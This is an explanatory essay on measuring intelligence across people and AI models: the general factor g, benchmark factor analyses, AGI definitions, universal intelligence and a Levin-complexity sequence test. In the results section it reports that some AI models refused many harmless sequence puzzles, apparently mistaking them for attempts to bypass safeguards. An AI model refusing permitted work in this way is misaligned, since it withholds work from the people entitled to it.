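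Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that each mental test draws on many small processes, and that tests correlate because they share some of them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains that, in his account, the positive correlation among tests (the "positive manifold") is essentially a measurement artefact. Suppose the brain has 1,000 independent processes of varying quality, and each test score is the sum of a random half of them. Any two tests then share about 250 of their 500 processes, so their scores correlate at about 0.5, which is close to what psychologists find, even though the people in this example have 1,000 unrelated abilities and no general one. An AI built from different processes would produce a different pattern of correlations.

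A third theory, mutualism, holds that improving one ability helps improve others. A large vocabulary makes it easier to follow a difficult argument, and good reasoning helps a reader work out what a new word means. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* followed 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with higher scores in one ability gained more in the other. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a model with a single underlying g. The study covers only two abilities, though, and can't explain correlations that already existed at 14. If mutualism is right, g arises as people's abilities develop together, and an AI whose developers trained each skill separately might not have it.

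The theories also have different implications for human enhancement. If g is a single cause, strengthening it would improve every ability. If Thomson was right, geneticists would have to improve many processes, each of which helps only with the tasks that use it. Under mutualism, an improvement in one ability would spread to the others over several years.

### General factors in language models

Ilić and Gignac applied factor analysis to 591 language models and 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor explained 66% of the variance. A weaker second factor linked specialised knowledge with reading. Nine of the 12 tests came from the same collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and the three measures of knowledge were nearly interchangeable, with correlations of 0.98 or more.

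Later studies found something similar. Krakauer used major models from 2019 to 2025. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) took its scores from a public leaderboard. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) also took scores from a public leaderboard and included benchmarks meant to resemble paid work.

| Study | Models with full results | Tests | Share of variance on the largest dimension | Next dimension |
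|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | Knowledge and reading |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | None retained |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% | None retained |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | Advanced reasoning against routine execution |

Saying that one dimension accounts for a high percentage of the variance is largely another way of saying that the tests correlate highly on average. The average correlation in Zhu's data was 0.79, and if 12 tests all correlated at 0.79, one dimension would account for 81% of the variance.

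Other researchers have found more factors. An earlier study of 29 models by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, which Kearns (2026) reviews in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found an average correlation of 0.56. The study's three factors were reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, according to the *ADELE technical blog*. Zhu cites another study that found eight factors in 60 models and 44 benchmarks, and notes that the number of factors depends partly on the statistical rule for deciding which ones to keep.

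Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, the largest dimension explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four released after September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Four models are far too few to establish this, as Krakauer acknowledges. Even if their scores were random, the largest dimension would explain at least a third of the variance. Correlations also weaken when every model in the sample is strong, just as height poorly predicts skill among professional basketball players.

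Krakauer subtracted the general factor from five benchmark scores, found mostly negative correlations among the remainders, averaging −0.24, and took them as a sign of underlying specialised abilities. But the correlations would average about −0.25 whatever the models are like, because subtracting a nearly equally weighted average from five scores leaves remainders that add up to about zero. It is more informative that competition mathematics still grouped with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with short programming tasks.

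### Why the factor is so strong in models

Later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, which is enough to make unrelated abilities correlate. In Krakauer's data, release date explains between 47% and 72% of the variance on each benchmark. That alone would produce correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7, even if abilities were uncorrelated among models released at the same time. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the largest dimension's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. A similar adjustment by Zhu lowered the general factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the estimate is so uncertain that the true drop could be zero. These adjustments also remove real progress, so they would hide a general ability that improved steadily every year.

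Model size has a similar effect. A model with more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, can learn more of everything in its data. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of parameters and the general factor, with the sharpest gains below about ten billion parameters. Zhu reports that when Kearns adjusted scores for model size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

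Language models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text. A model trained on more of this text learns more law, medicine and history, because the text covers all three. Its scores in these subjects then rise together without any shared skill behind them. This resembles Thomson's explanation of g, with passages of text in place of mental processes.

Some of the contrast between people and language models comes from the tests. People's scores vary with sleep, mood and effort, which weakens the correlations between tests. Ilić and Gignac report a median reliability of 0.97 for their model tests and suggest that the parts of a human IQ test have a reliability of about 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Correcting for that noise raises the average human correlation from about 0.47 to about 0.6. The model tests were also mostly verbal. Human verbal tests correlate with each other at 0.55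 to 0.60, or roughly 0.74 after the same correction. On comparable tests, the general factor may be about as strong in people as in language models.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two extreme explanations for why AI models' abilities rise together. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines success at tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only improve a model at all of them at once. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but they rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

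In Epoch AI's analysis of models up to GPT-5, the largest dimension captured about half of the variance. The next one, barely distinguishable from noise, separated models good at carrying out long tasks on computers from models good at vision and mathematics. A colleague recognised it as a description of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Progress in one area had not carried over fully to another, which Epoch AI counts as slight evidence for the contingent world. In that world, an ability keeps improving only while developers keep paying for training aimed at it, and a curve of general capability mostly reflects how widely they spend.

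### Whether people and models share a factor

People and AI systems could each have a general factor without it being the same one. *CogBattery* (2026) gave people and language models the same tasks and found two dimensions among 54 models. Working-memory tasks correlated at 0.32 in people but 0.08 in models, and unreliable scores can't explain the difference. Another pair of tasks correlated at 0.06 in people but 0.44 in models. Overall, tasks meant to test the same ability correlated more strongly in people than in models, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may be no difference. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) also found that abilities that group together in people do not necessarily do so in models.

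Before comparing the scores of people and AI systems, researchers would have to check for measurement invariance, meaning that a test measures the same thing in both groups. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems human tests, says that without this check we cannot treat a model's score as equivalent to a person's. Repeating a list of digits shows how much a person can hold in mind, because the digits are gone once the tester has read them out. A language model still has the list in its input and can copy it, so its score does not measure the same ability.

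Tests can also have a different order of difficulty for people than for AI systems. Most people find simple visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many language models have shown the opposite pattern. No single scale can rank the difficulty of these two tests correctly for both groups. If we put people and models in one sample, scores on the two tests could correlate negatively, although they correlate positively within each group.

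Researchers often call the abilities of AI "jagged" because models do very well at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. This description uses the human profile as the standard for smoothness. People's abilities line up along a common axis because their brains are alike, and language models have a common axis of their own because developers build them in similar ways. The two axes point in somewhat different directions. Human abilities would also look jagged by the standard of bats, because people are much better than bats at vision and much worse at sonar.

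### A definition of AGI based on human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) deliberately use the human profile as the standard. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapt the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model into ten domains worth ten points each, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

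| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

An overall benchmark index would hide GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories. However well it did in exams, GPT-5 could not keep learning from experience as a new employee does. Another advantage of the definition, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), is that a developer can't claim success by picking the areas where its system excels, because psychologists settled the list of abilities beforehand. The paper also finds the definition ambiguous about whether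 it is enough for a system to perform well when someone prompts it.

The list still involves choices. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the definition leaves out six of the 16 broad human abilities, which involve the body and senses such as touch and smell. Equal weighting is also a choice, and it makes speed count as much as reasoning. The score also has a ceiling, which limits its use as an axis for a growth curve. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a later model that proves new theorems would score no higher in that domain.

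### How to average uneven abilities

Adding up points lets a strength make up for a weakness. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with no long-term memory isn't general, however well it does elsewhere. He proposes a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

average = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in the n domains. With p = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. With p = −1, it is the harmonic mean. Lower values of p penalise uneven scores more.

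| System | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 90 | 10 | 50 | 30 | 18 |
| Balanced | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The uneven system scores higher on the arithmetic mean and lower on the other two. With several abilities, the ranking of minds depends on how we combine them, whereas changing the spacing on a single scale doesn't affect the ranking.

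The right average depends on how tasks use the abilities. Suppose the scores are percentage chances of success. If half of all tasks need only the first ability and half need only the second, the arithmetic mean suits the work, and the uneven system completes 50% of tasks while the balanced one completes 45%. If every task needs both abilities in turn, the geometric mean suits it better, because the uneven system completes only 9% (0.9 × 0.1) and the balanced one about 20%.

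Fourati applied these averages to the ten domains. GPT-5 scores 58 on the arithmetic mean (he uses a slightly different total), 16 on the geometric mean, and 24 when he averages over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 scores 7 on the last measure. He prefers that measure partly because GPT-5's 24 is closer to its results on a hard benchmark of abstract puzzles.

The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of full marks. GPT-5 scores 16 with that substitution, but would have scored about 39 if its zero had been replaced with 1%. The size of the penalty therefore depends largely on a number chosen to keep the result above zero.

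The choice of average also changes the shape of a growth curve, so forecasters using different averages could see the same progress as a small step or an explosion. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for storing memories and is otherwise identical. The arithmetic mean would rise from 58 to 61, while the geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55.

### Several abilities, or generality

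Researchers can also keep the abilities separate. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every evaluation assumes some theory of what capability is, and that evaluators should state theirs. One option is a version of item response theory with several abilities:

probability of a correct answer = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)

Here σ is the logistic curve, θ₁ and θ₂ are two abilities, a₁ and a₂ measure how much the question depends on each, and b is its difficulty. In this model, a strong ability can make up for a weak one. Other models list the skills each question tests and assume that a test-taker needs either all of them or any one of them. They also allow for slips and lucky guesses.

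All these models treat errors as random, an assumption that fits people better than AI systems. Jo and Wilson point out that rewording a question or changing its format can shift a language model's performance systematically. An evaluator who tests only one wording may mistake sensitivity to that wording for a lack of ability.

A more radical proposal is to measure generality instead of intelligence. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI: that we want systems that can do many things, that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and that a real hidden property explains success. They keep only the first, which they call generality, and define it as a model's average performance across all the tasks it might face. An engineer who wants a robot to play handball, badminton and polo can aim for a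 good average without believing in "athletic intelligence". In their comparison, the models that did best on abstract puzzles were not always the ones that users preferred.

Averaging performance across tasks avoids a dispute about what intelligence is, but someone still has to decide how common each task is. Which model scores higher depends on whether the tasks include more programming or more conversation. Because the average is an arithmetic mean, it can also hide a complete failure at a rare but important task.

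For that reason, Dhar and colleagues also define a second measure of generality, based on how success falls as tasks get harder. It is higher when success is less spread out over levels of difficulty. A system that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond therefore scores higher than one that does the same up to difficulty 2. The measure describes the pattern of a system's successes, not how capable the system is.

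### How much one number leaves out

Critics of a single scale can point to large failures that it hides. Epoch AI acknowledges that its index may give a low score to a highly specialised model that is very capable in its own field. Krakauer suggests discussing the dimensions of intelligence instead of general intelligence, so that animals and machines can occupy different parts of a space of abilities. There may be no way to rank two minds in such a space until someone decides how much each ability counts.

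Defenders reply that a useful summary doesn't have to correspond to a single thing inside the mind. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares intelligence to strength. Different measures of strength also correlate, and we can call a weightlifter stronger than an accountant without believing that strength comes from a single organ.

The best evidence for this reply is that one number predicts a model's performance on many benchmarks fairly well. Epoch AI compared model rankings across 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. The correlation was almost as high between different kinds of benchmark (0.68) as between similar ones (0.79). Epoch AI also warns that comparing models released years apart inflates these correlations.

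In a more demanding test, Zhu predicted models' scores on each of four economic benchmarks from their results on the other 11. Release date and model size alone explained 46% of the variance. A simple average of the other scores explained 77%, and using three separate factors raised this only to 81%. The extra factors improved predictions only with linear methods, which fitted the data best, and made them worse with methods based on decision trees.

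Zhu's result applies to existing models on one leaderboard, and the other 11 benchmarks included the remaining economic ones. A single index might be a much worse predictor for a new kind of mind. Early generations of enhanced people would still have human brains, so g would probably work about as well for them as it does for us. But giving a language model a lasting memory might make it far more useful as a colleague while barely changing its score on today's benchmarks.

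## Can intelligence be measured in units that do not depend on human scores?

IQ ranks people against other people, and the ECI compares AI models with one another on benchmarks that people wrote. Neither has a unit that would clearly mean the same thing for a mind far more intelligent than either group. The nearest precedent is chess, where programs have been much stronger than any person for about 20 years and still have ratings.

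### Chess programs that no human can beat

Magnus Carlsen's chess rating peaked at 2,882 in 2014, the highest any person has reached. Computer rating lists put the strongest programs at around 3,600. By the Elo formula, Carlsen would score about 1.6 points in 100 games against them, or roughly three draws and 97 losses.

Nobody has played enough games of this kind to check the figure, which comes instead from a chain of opponents. Testers rate the best programs against slightly weaker ones, and those against weaker ones still, down to programs that people could once play on even terms. Random errors in the links partly cancel out, but systematic errors add up. If the Elo curve exaggerates every link by 10%, a true gap of 650 points appears as 715. Programmers find that a new version of a program often gains more points against its predecessor than against unrelated programs, so the measured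 gap also depends on which programs play each other.

People and programs also have separate rating pools. Elo ratings measure only differences within a pool, so only games between people and programs can connect the two, and most of the informative ones are old. A program that starts without a knight can still have a close game with a grandmaster, but converting the result into a rating difference requires knowing how many Elo points a knight is worth at that level.

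Draws compress the ratings at the top of the scale. Most experts believe that perfect play in chess leads to a draw. If one program beats another twice in 100 games and draws the rest, it scores 51% and is only 7 points stronger. If today's best program would draw 90% of its games against a perfect player and lose the other 10%, the perfect player would be only 35 points ahead. Testers get more decisive games by starting from unbalanced positions, but then the gap depends on the positions they choose. A rating curve that flattens near perfect play reflects a limit of chess, and not necessarily a limit of the players' intelligence.

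### The share of people who succeed

Another approach is to measure how hard tasks are for humanity as a whole. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose the scale

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the probability that a randomly chosen person succeeds at a task and B is the base of the logarithm. With a base of 10, each level is ten times as rare as the one below.

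| Level | Share of people who succeed | Number out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 800 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| 9 | 1 in a billion | 8 |
| 9.9 | 1 in 8 billion | 1 |

The scale ends just below level 10, because level 10 means one person in 10 billion and fewer than 10 billion people are alive. A task that nobody can do has a p of zero and an infinite level, whether it is slightly or vastly too hard. The IQ scale has the same ceiling because it also expresses rank in a population.

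IQ and levels space the ranks differently. Suppose four tasks require IQs above 100, 130, 160 and 190. Their levels are about 0.3, 1.6, 4.5 and 9.0, so equal steps of 30 IQ points become steps of 1.3, 2.9 and 4.5 levels. Steady growth in IQ is therefore accelerating growth in levels.

Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues estimated p from existing tests. They used questions from PISA (which tests 15-year-olds), TIMSS (schoolchildren's mathematics and science), the ICAR reasoning tests, a short intelligence test from the UK Biobank health study, and 401 questions designed to check the reliability of language models. One language model rated how much each question demands on 18 dimensions, including attention, comprehension, logical reasoning and several kinds of knowledge. Other models received a question, a description of the people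 who had answered it and their success rate, then estimated the success rate for the whole world, allowing for age, schooling, language and health.

To check the second job, the researchers gave the models the results of one subgroup, such as younger people, and asked them to predict the results of all test-takers. On ICAR, the predictions were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, they were off by 12 to 16 points and correlated with the true rates at only about 0.5 to 0.7, while the subgroups' unadjusted success rates correlated at about 0.83. The language models therefore made the ranking of the TIMSS questions worse, and going from a test sample to the whole world is a much larger step than going from a subgroup to its sample.

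The researchers also checked whether a level means the same thing on every dimension by estimating the base that best fits each one. For volume (how much material a task involves), the base was about 32, so each level was about 32 times as rare as the last. The base was about 17 for attention, 6.7 for metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and 5.1 for knowledge. For comprehension and spatial reasoning it was close to 1, so people found questions rated as more demanding hardly any harder. The raw levels therefore can't be compared across dimensions, though these estimates could be used to put the dimensions on a common scale.

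Rarity is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Only a few people know what a particular family ate last night, so a question about it would rank near level 9, even though answering it takes no intelligence.

### Performance in every possible environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a definition that doesn't mention people. They imagine an agent that interacts with an environment in turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins, the agent guesses the number of heads, and a correct guess earns a dollar. Almost any task can take this form. The agent's universal intelligence is

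Υ = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

Here V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment, which is at most 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

The weighting is meant to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. For example, most people expect 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity.

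An agent that acts at random is at the bottom of Legg and Hutter's scale, if we leave out agents that try to fail. AIXI is at the top. It is an ideal agent that weighs every environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because it can only play chess. A simple program that records which actions led to rewards scores higher. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank.

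Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no method can find the shortest program in every case. Researchers can approximate it with enough computation, but *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) notes that having to approximate it makes a practical test hard to build.

The scale is also poor for plotting the growth of very capable minds. Υ has a maximum, so any curve that keeps rising must eventually flatten. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet environments of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add at most 2^−1000 to an agent's score, or about 10^−301. An AI could go from average to superhuman at every difficult task and its score would barely change.

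A deeper objection is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more precisely on which universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) is used as the reference. Switching machines changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, since one can add a translator to the program. This is harmless for many purposes, but a 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

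Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how strongly the choice of reference machine can affect scores. They built reference machines that give a high weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows a certain routine, but never rewards it again once it departs from that routine. An agent that expects such a world will stick to the routine and never discover that departing from it would not end its rewards. With one choice of machine, AIXI scores close to the minimum. For any program, even one that always takes the same action, there is a machine that gives it a score close to the maximum. They conclude that this measure of intelligence is entirely subjective.

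These machines are contrived, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of the "natural" machines that might give sensible scores instead. One suggestion is to allow only machines with a short translator to or from some standard machine. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), this just moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine.

### Learning from less

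The AI researcher François Chollet objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to equating intelligence with skill. Developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a particular task by supplying enough training data or building in enough knowledge. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Simplified, his formula is an average over many tasks of

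skill reached × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalising is harder the more the test situations differ from the practice ones. On this definition, a model trained on ten times as much data as its predecessor may be much more skilled without being more intelligent.

The result depends heavily on how we count prior knowledge. Suppose two systems reach the same skill level, one after 10 units of experience and the other after 1,000. If neither knew anything beforehand, the first is 100 times as efficient. If both started with 990 units of relevant knowledge, the totals are 1,000 and 1,990, and the first is only about twice as efficient. We would have to decide how much knowledge evolution built into the human brain, and whether the text a language model trained on counts as experience or as prior knowledge.

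Chollet defined these quantities using the lengths of programs, so they also depend on a reference machine. He also created ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, points out that ARC itself does not use this mathematics. People designed most of the puzzles by hand, calibrated them against human performance, and had to redesign them when AI models mastered them.

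### Difficulty as the length of a search

Hernández-Orallo's test, C-test ONE, is the most direct attempt so far to build a scale that reaches beyond people and current AI. It uses sequences with a hidden rule, like those in IQ tests. He and Neus Minaya-Collado published the original C-test (C for comprehension) in 1998. They generated letter sequences with short programs for a very simple computer. Their measure of a sequence's difficulty started from the length of the shortest program that could produce it.

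The new test is based on Levin complexity, which the mathematician Leonid Levin introduced in 1973:

Kt = the smallest value of (program length in bits + log₂ of the steps it runs), over all programs that produce the answer

The formula comes from a search that tries every program, short ones first, and gives each one more and more time. If the right program is 20 bits long and runs for 1,024 steps, the search needs at most about 2^20 × 1,024 steps, or about a billion. The base-2 logarithm of that product is 20 + 10 = 30, so Kt is 30 bits. One more bit would double the number of steps. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt can be calculated, because the search can discard programs that have already run for too long.

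Finding a rule from a sequence is much harder than producing a sequence from a rule. A weak examiner can therefore set questions for a stronger mind, just as someone who can multiply two large primes can ask others to factor the product. The examiner can also say how hard a question is before anyone has solved it.

In C-test ONE, a small language model replaces the simple computer. Its "programs" are descriptions in plain English or pseudocode. A description's size in bits is −log₂ of the probability the model assigns to the description's words, given the sequence. A phrase with a probability of one in a thousand adds about 10 bits. The number of steps is the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model generates before the answer.

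This choice addresses one weakness of the older measures. A list of the kings of England is an easy sequence for a language model, as it is for an educated person, but on a simple computer it would be a long string of arbitrary letters.

Hernández-Orallo produced the questions in five steps:

1. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash received a theme, such as chess openings, and a target number of facts to recall and operations to perform. It wrote a rule and the sequence that follows from it.
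2. The same model, in a separate context without the original answer, followed the rule again several times. If the results disagreed, he discarded the question.
3. Gemini wrote other descriptions of the rule, as well as rival rules that fit the first terms but continue differently. If a rival cost about as little as the real rule, he showed more terms, until every rival cost clearly more. Otherwise he rejected the question as ambiguous. The letters a, b, b, c, c fail this check, because the next one could be c (one a, two b's, three c's) or d (one a, then two of each letter).
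4. The reference model saw the opening terms together with various hints. The cheapest hint that let it continue correctly, usually for up to 20 terms, gave the question's difficulty in bits.
5. Twelve other models saw only the opening terms and had three attempts at the next five. An attempt counted only if all five were right.

### One sequence from start to finish

One question begins yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5. The rule is to write the months backwards, keep the first three letters and add the term's number. January and February both end in "ary", so both give "yra".

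The main reference model was Qwen3-14B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. For this model, the shortest description of the whole sequence takes 128 bits. A rival rule would make the question ambiguous if it took at most 20.6 bits more, the number needed to add an exception to a rule. The shortest rival takes 159.5 bits, which is 31.5 more, so five terms are enough to settle the continuation.

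The researcher then tried hints on Qwen3-14B and asked for the next 20 terms.

| Hint | Cost in bits | Tokens written | Correct terms out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3,000 | 0 |
| nth month | 38.4 | 6,000 | 4 |
| Month names reversed | 39.5 | 1,792 | 20 |
| English month names reversed | 44.2 | 2,496 | 20 |

Without a hint, the model treated the letters as numbers and looked for differences between them. Of the hints that succeeded, "Month names reversed" took the fewest bits. The base-2 logarithm of 1,792 is 10.8, so the question's difficulty is 39.5 + 10.8 = 50.3 bits. The hint "Months reversed" would have taken slightly fewer bits, but nobody ran it. All the difficulties in the test are upper limits because an untried hint might take fewer bits.

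The correct continuation is enu6, ylu7, tsu8, reb9, reb10. The six strongest of the 12 models got it right every time. The most common mistake was to restart the letters from January, giving yra6, yra7, hcr8.

The same question has a difficulty of 114 bits with the smaller Qwen3-8B as the reference model and 128 bits with Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, because both needed the full rule, rather than a short hint, to continue the sequence. The search is more than 10^23 times longer at 128 bits than at 50. The sequence was the same in each case, so a question's difficulty depends heavily on the reference model.

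### How the models did

Gemini produced 151 questions, of which 107 passed the second step. Of those, 71 were unambiguous when measured with Qwen3-14B, and 51 of the 71 had a hint or rule that let Qwen3-14B continue them. Only the difficulties of these 51 count towards the results. Phi-4-reasoning certified 38 questions and Qwen3-8B certified 32.

The 12 models tested ranged from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Their success fell steadily as the number of bits rose.

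| Difficulty in bits | Questions | Success, all 12 models | Success, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.87 to −0.67. After the test, Hernández-Orallo found that three of the 51 sequences had a simpler reading that the filters had missed. Without those three sequences, the correlation would have been −0.84.

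This is a good result for a measure that uses no data about who solved what, but it gives little support to Levin's formula. The hint term alone, without the term for steps, did almost as well, at −0.78. Even the number of letters in a description of the rule reached about −0.7 with Qwen3-14B. Much of the result may be due to rules that take longer to state being harder to discover.

A model's ability on the test is the difficulty at which its fitted chance of success is 50%. This was about 160 bits for GPT-5.6 Sol, 143 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 87 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Ten of the models also have ECI scores, and the two rankings correlated at +0.76. The results for some Anthropic models are less certain because those models refused many of the questions and other models answered in their place. This happened about two-fifths of the time for Claude Fable 5.1. The models may have refused because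 the odd strings resembled attempts to get around their safeguards.

The most striking claim is that a much weaker model certified questions that the strongest one, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly fails. This claim rests on only ten questions, which range from 190 bits, where GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted chance of success falls below a third, to 380 bits, the difficulty of the hardest certified question. GPT-5.6 Sol still got 27% of its attempts at them right, and with so few questions, its true success rate across the range could easily be above a third. On seven of the ten, each of the six strongest models failed most of its attempts.

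The questions in this range also depend entirely on Qwen3-14B, because the other two reference models certified none of them. Two of the questions have a high measured difficulty partly because Qwen3-14B had to be told certain facts, and the strongest models solved those two on most attempts. Six others involve five or more operations, so gaps in Qwen3-14B's knowledge are less likely to explain their difficulty.

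### Are bits a ratio scale?

Hernández-Orallo argues that bits form a ratio scale, with a true zero, so that an ability of 160 bits is twice an ability of 80. To test this, he compared the 12 models' abilities under the three reference models. If the zero is real, changing the reference model should change the size of the unit but not shift the zero.

The data fit this prediction. Abilities measured under Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those under Qwen3-14B, and abilities under Phi-4-reasoning were about the same as under Qwen3-14B. The straight lines he fitted to the pairs passed within 7 bits of zero, which is within the margin of error. The number of bits for an individual question, such as the one about months, can differ greatly between reference models, but these differences largely average out.

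This is evidence that the three scales share a zero, but a different scale could pass the same test. If every ability under one reference model is 1.46 times the ability under another, then the squares of the abilities are also proportional, by a factor of 2.13. The comparison therefore can't show whether ability grows in proportion to bits, to their square or to some other power. The three reference models are also similar, since all were trained on large collections of human text and two belong to the same family.

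160 bits is twice 80 bits, but what the bits measure depends on Qwen3-14B. They measure how long a search would take if someone tried descriptions in order from most to least probable under Qwen3-14B. A sequence scores zero if Qwen3-14B continues it immediately without help, so zero does not mean a complete absence of intelligence.

The scale depends on human culture, even though it doesn't use human scores. The themes come from a model trained mostly on human writing, and the questions are in English and lean towards Western subjects. An intelligent alien that didn't know the names of our months would find yra1, yra2, hcr3 far harder than 50 bits suggests, and might fail questions that a child could answer.

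To measure much stronger minds, researchers would need stronger reference models, because the reference model must be able to carry out the rule. Qwen3-8B couldn't certify anything above 190 bits. Extending the scale through a series of reference models would bring back a chain like the one that links chess programs to people. The links might be more reliable than in chess if each change of reference model only rescales the unit, which researchers could check on questions that both models certify.

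### What one more bit means

Each additional bit doubles the size of the search. If each generation of AI gains 20 bits, the number of bits grows linearly, while the size of the search grows exponentially, by a factor of about a million per generation.

| Generation | Ability in bits | Percentage gain in bits | Length of the search, relative to generation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | 1 |
| 2 | 120 | 20% | 1 million |
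| 3 | 140 | 17% | 1 trillion |
| 4 | 160 | 14% | 10^18 |

If bits are a ratio scale of ability, each generation improves by a smaller percentage than the last, but if ability is proportional to the length of the search, each generation is a million times better. Hernández-Orallo notes that a linear gain in bits corresponds to exponential growth in searching, and he recommends bits for measuring the pace of AI progress. But the mathematics of the search doesn't determine whether bits or search length is the right measure of intelligence. Chess skill can likewise be measured in rating points or in odds.

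The models also don't perform this search. In a blind search, ten times the computing power would add only 3.3 bits. The gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is about 73 bits, so closing it that way would take roughly 10^22 times as much computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't use that much more. It does better because it generates promising rules sooner. At 39.5 bits, "Month names reversed" would be roughly the trillionth rule tried in a search guided by Qwen3-14B, but it might be among the first thousand for a stronger model, and finding it would then take only about 10 bits.

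A gain in bits therefore can't be converted into a gain in computing power, or the reverse, without knowing how the model improved. The 2026 results also come from a single round of testing on models of different sizes and prices, so they don't show whether AI has been gaining bits at a constant rate. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 140 bits and its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 143. This 3-bit gain is an increase of 2% in bits, or equivalent to a search eight times as long, and is small enough to be chance.

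Inferring rules from sequences is only one part of intelligence. Hernández-Orallo suggests extending the method to games, where difficulty would be measured by the complexity of describing a successful strategy. The present test does not require planning over months, judging what another person wants or choosing which problem is worth solving.

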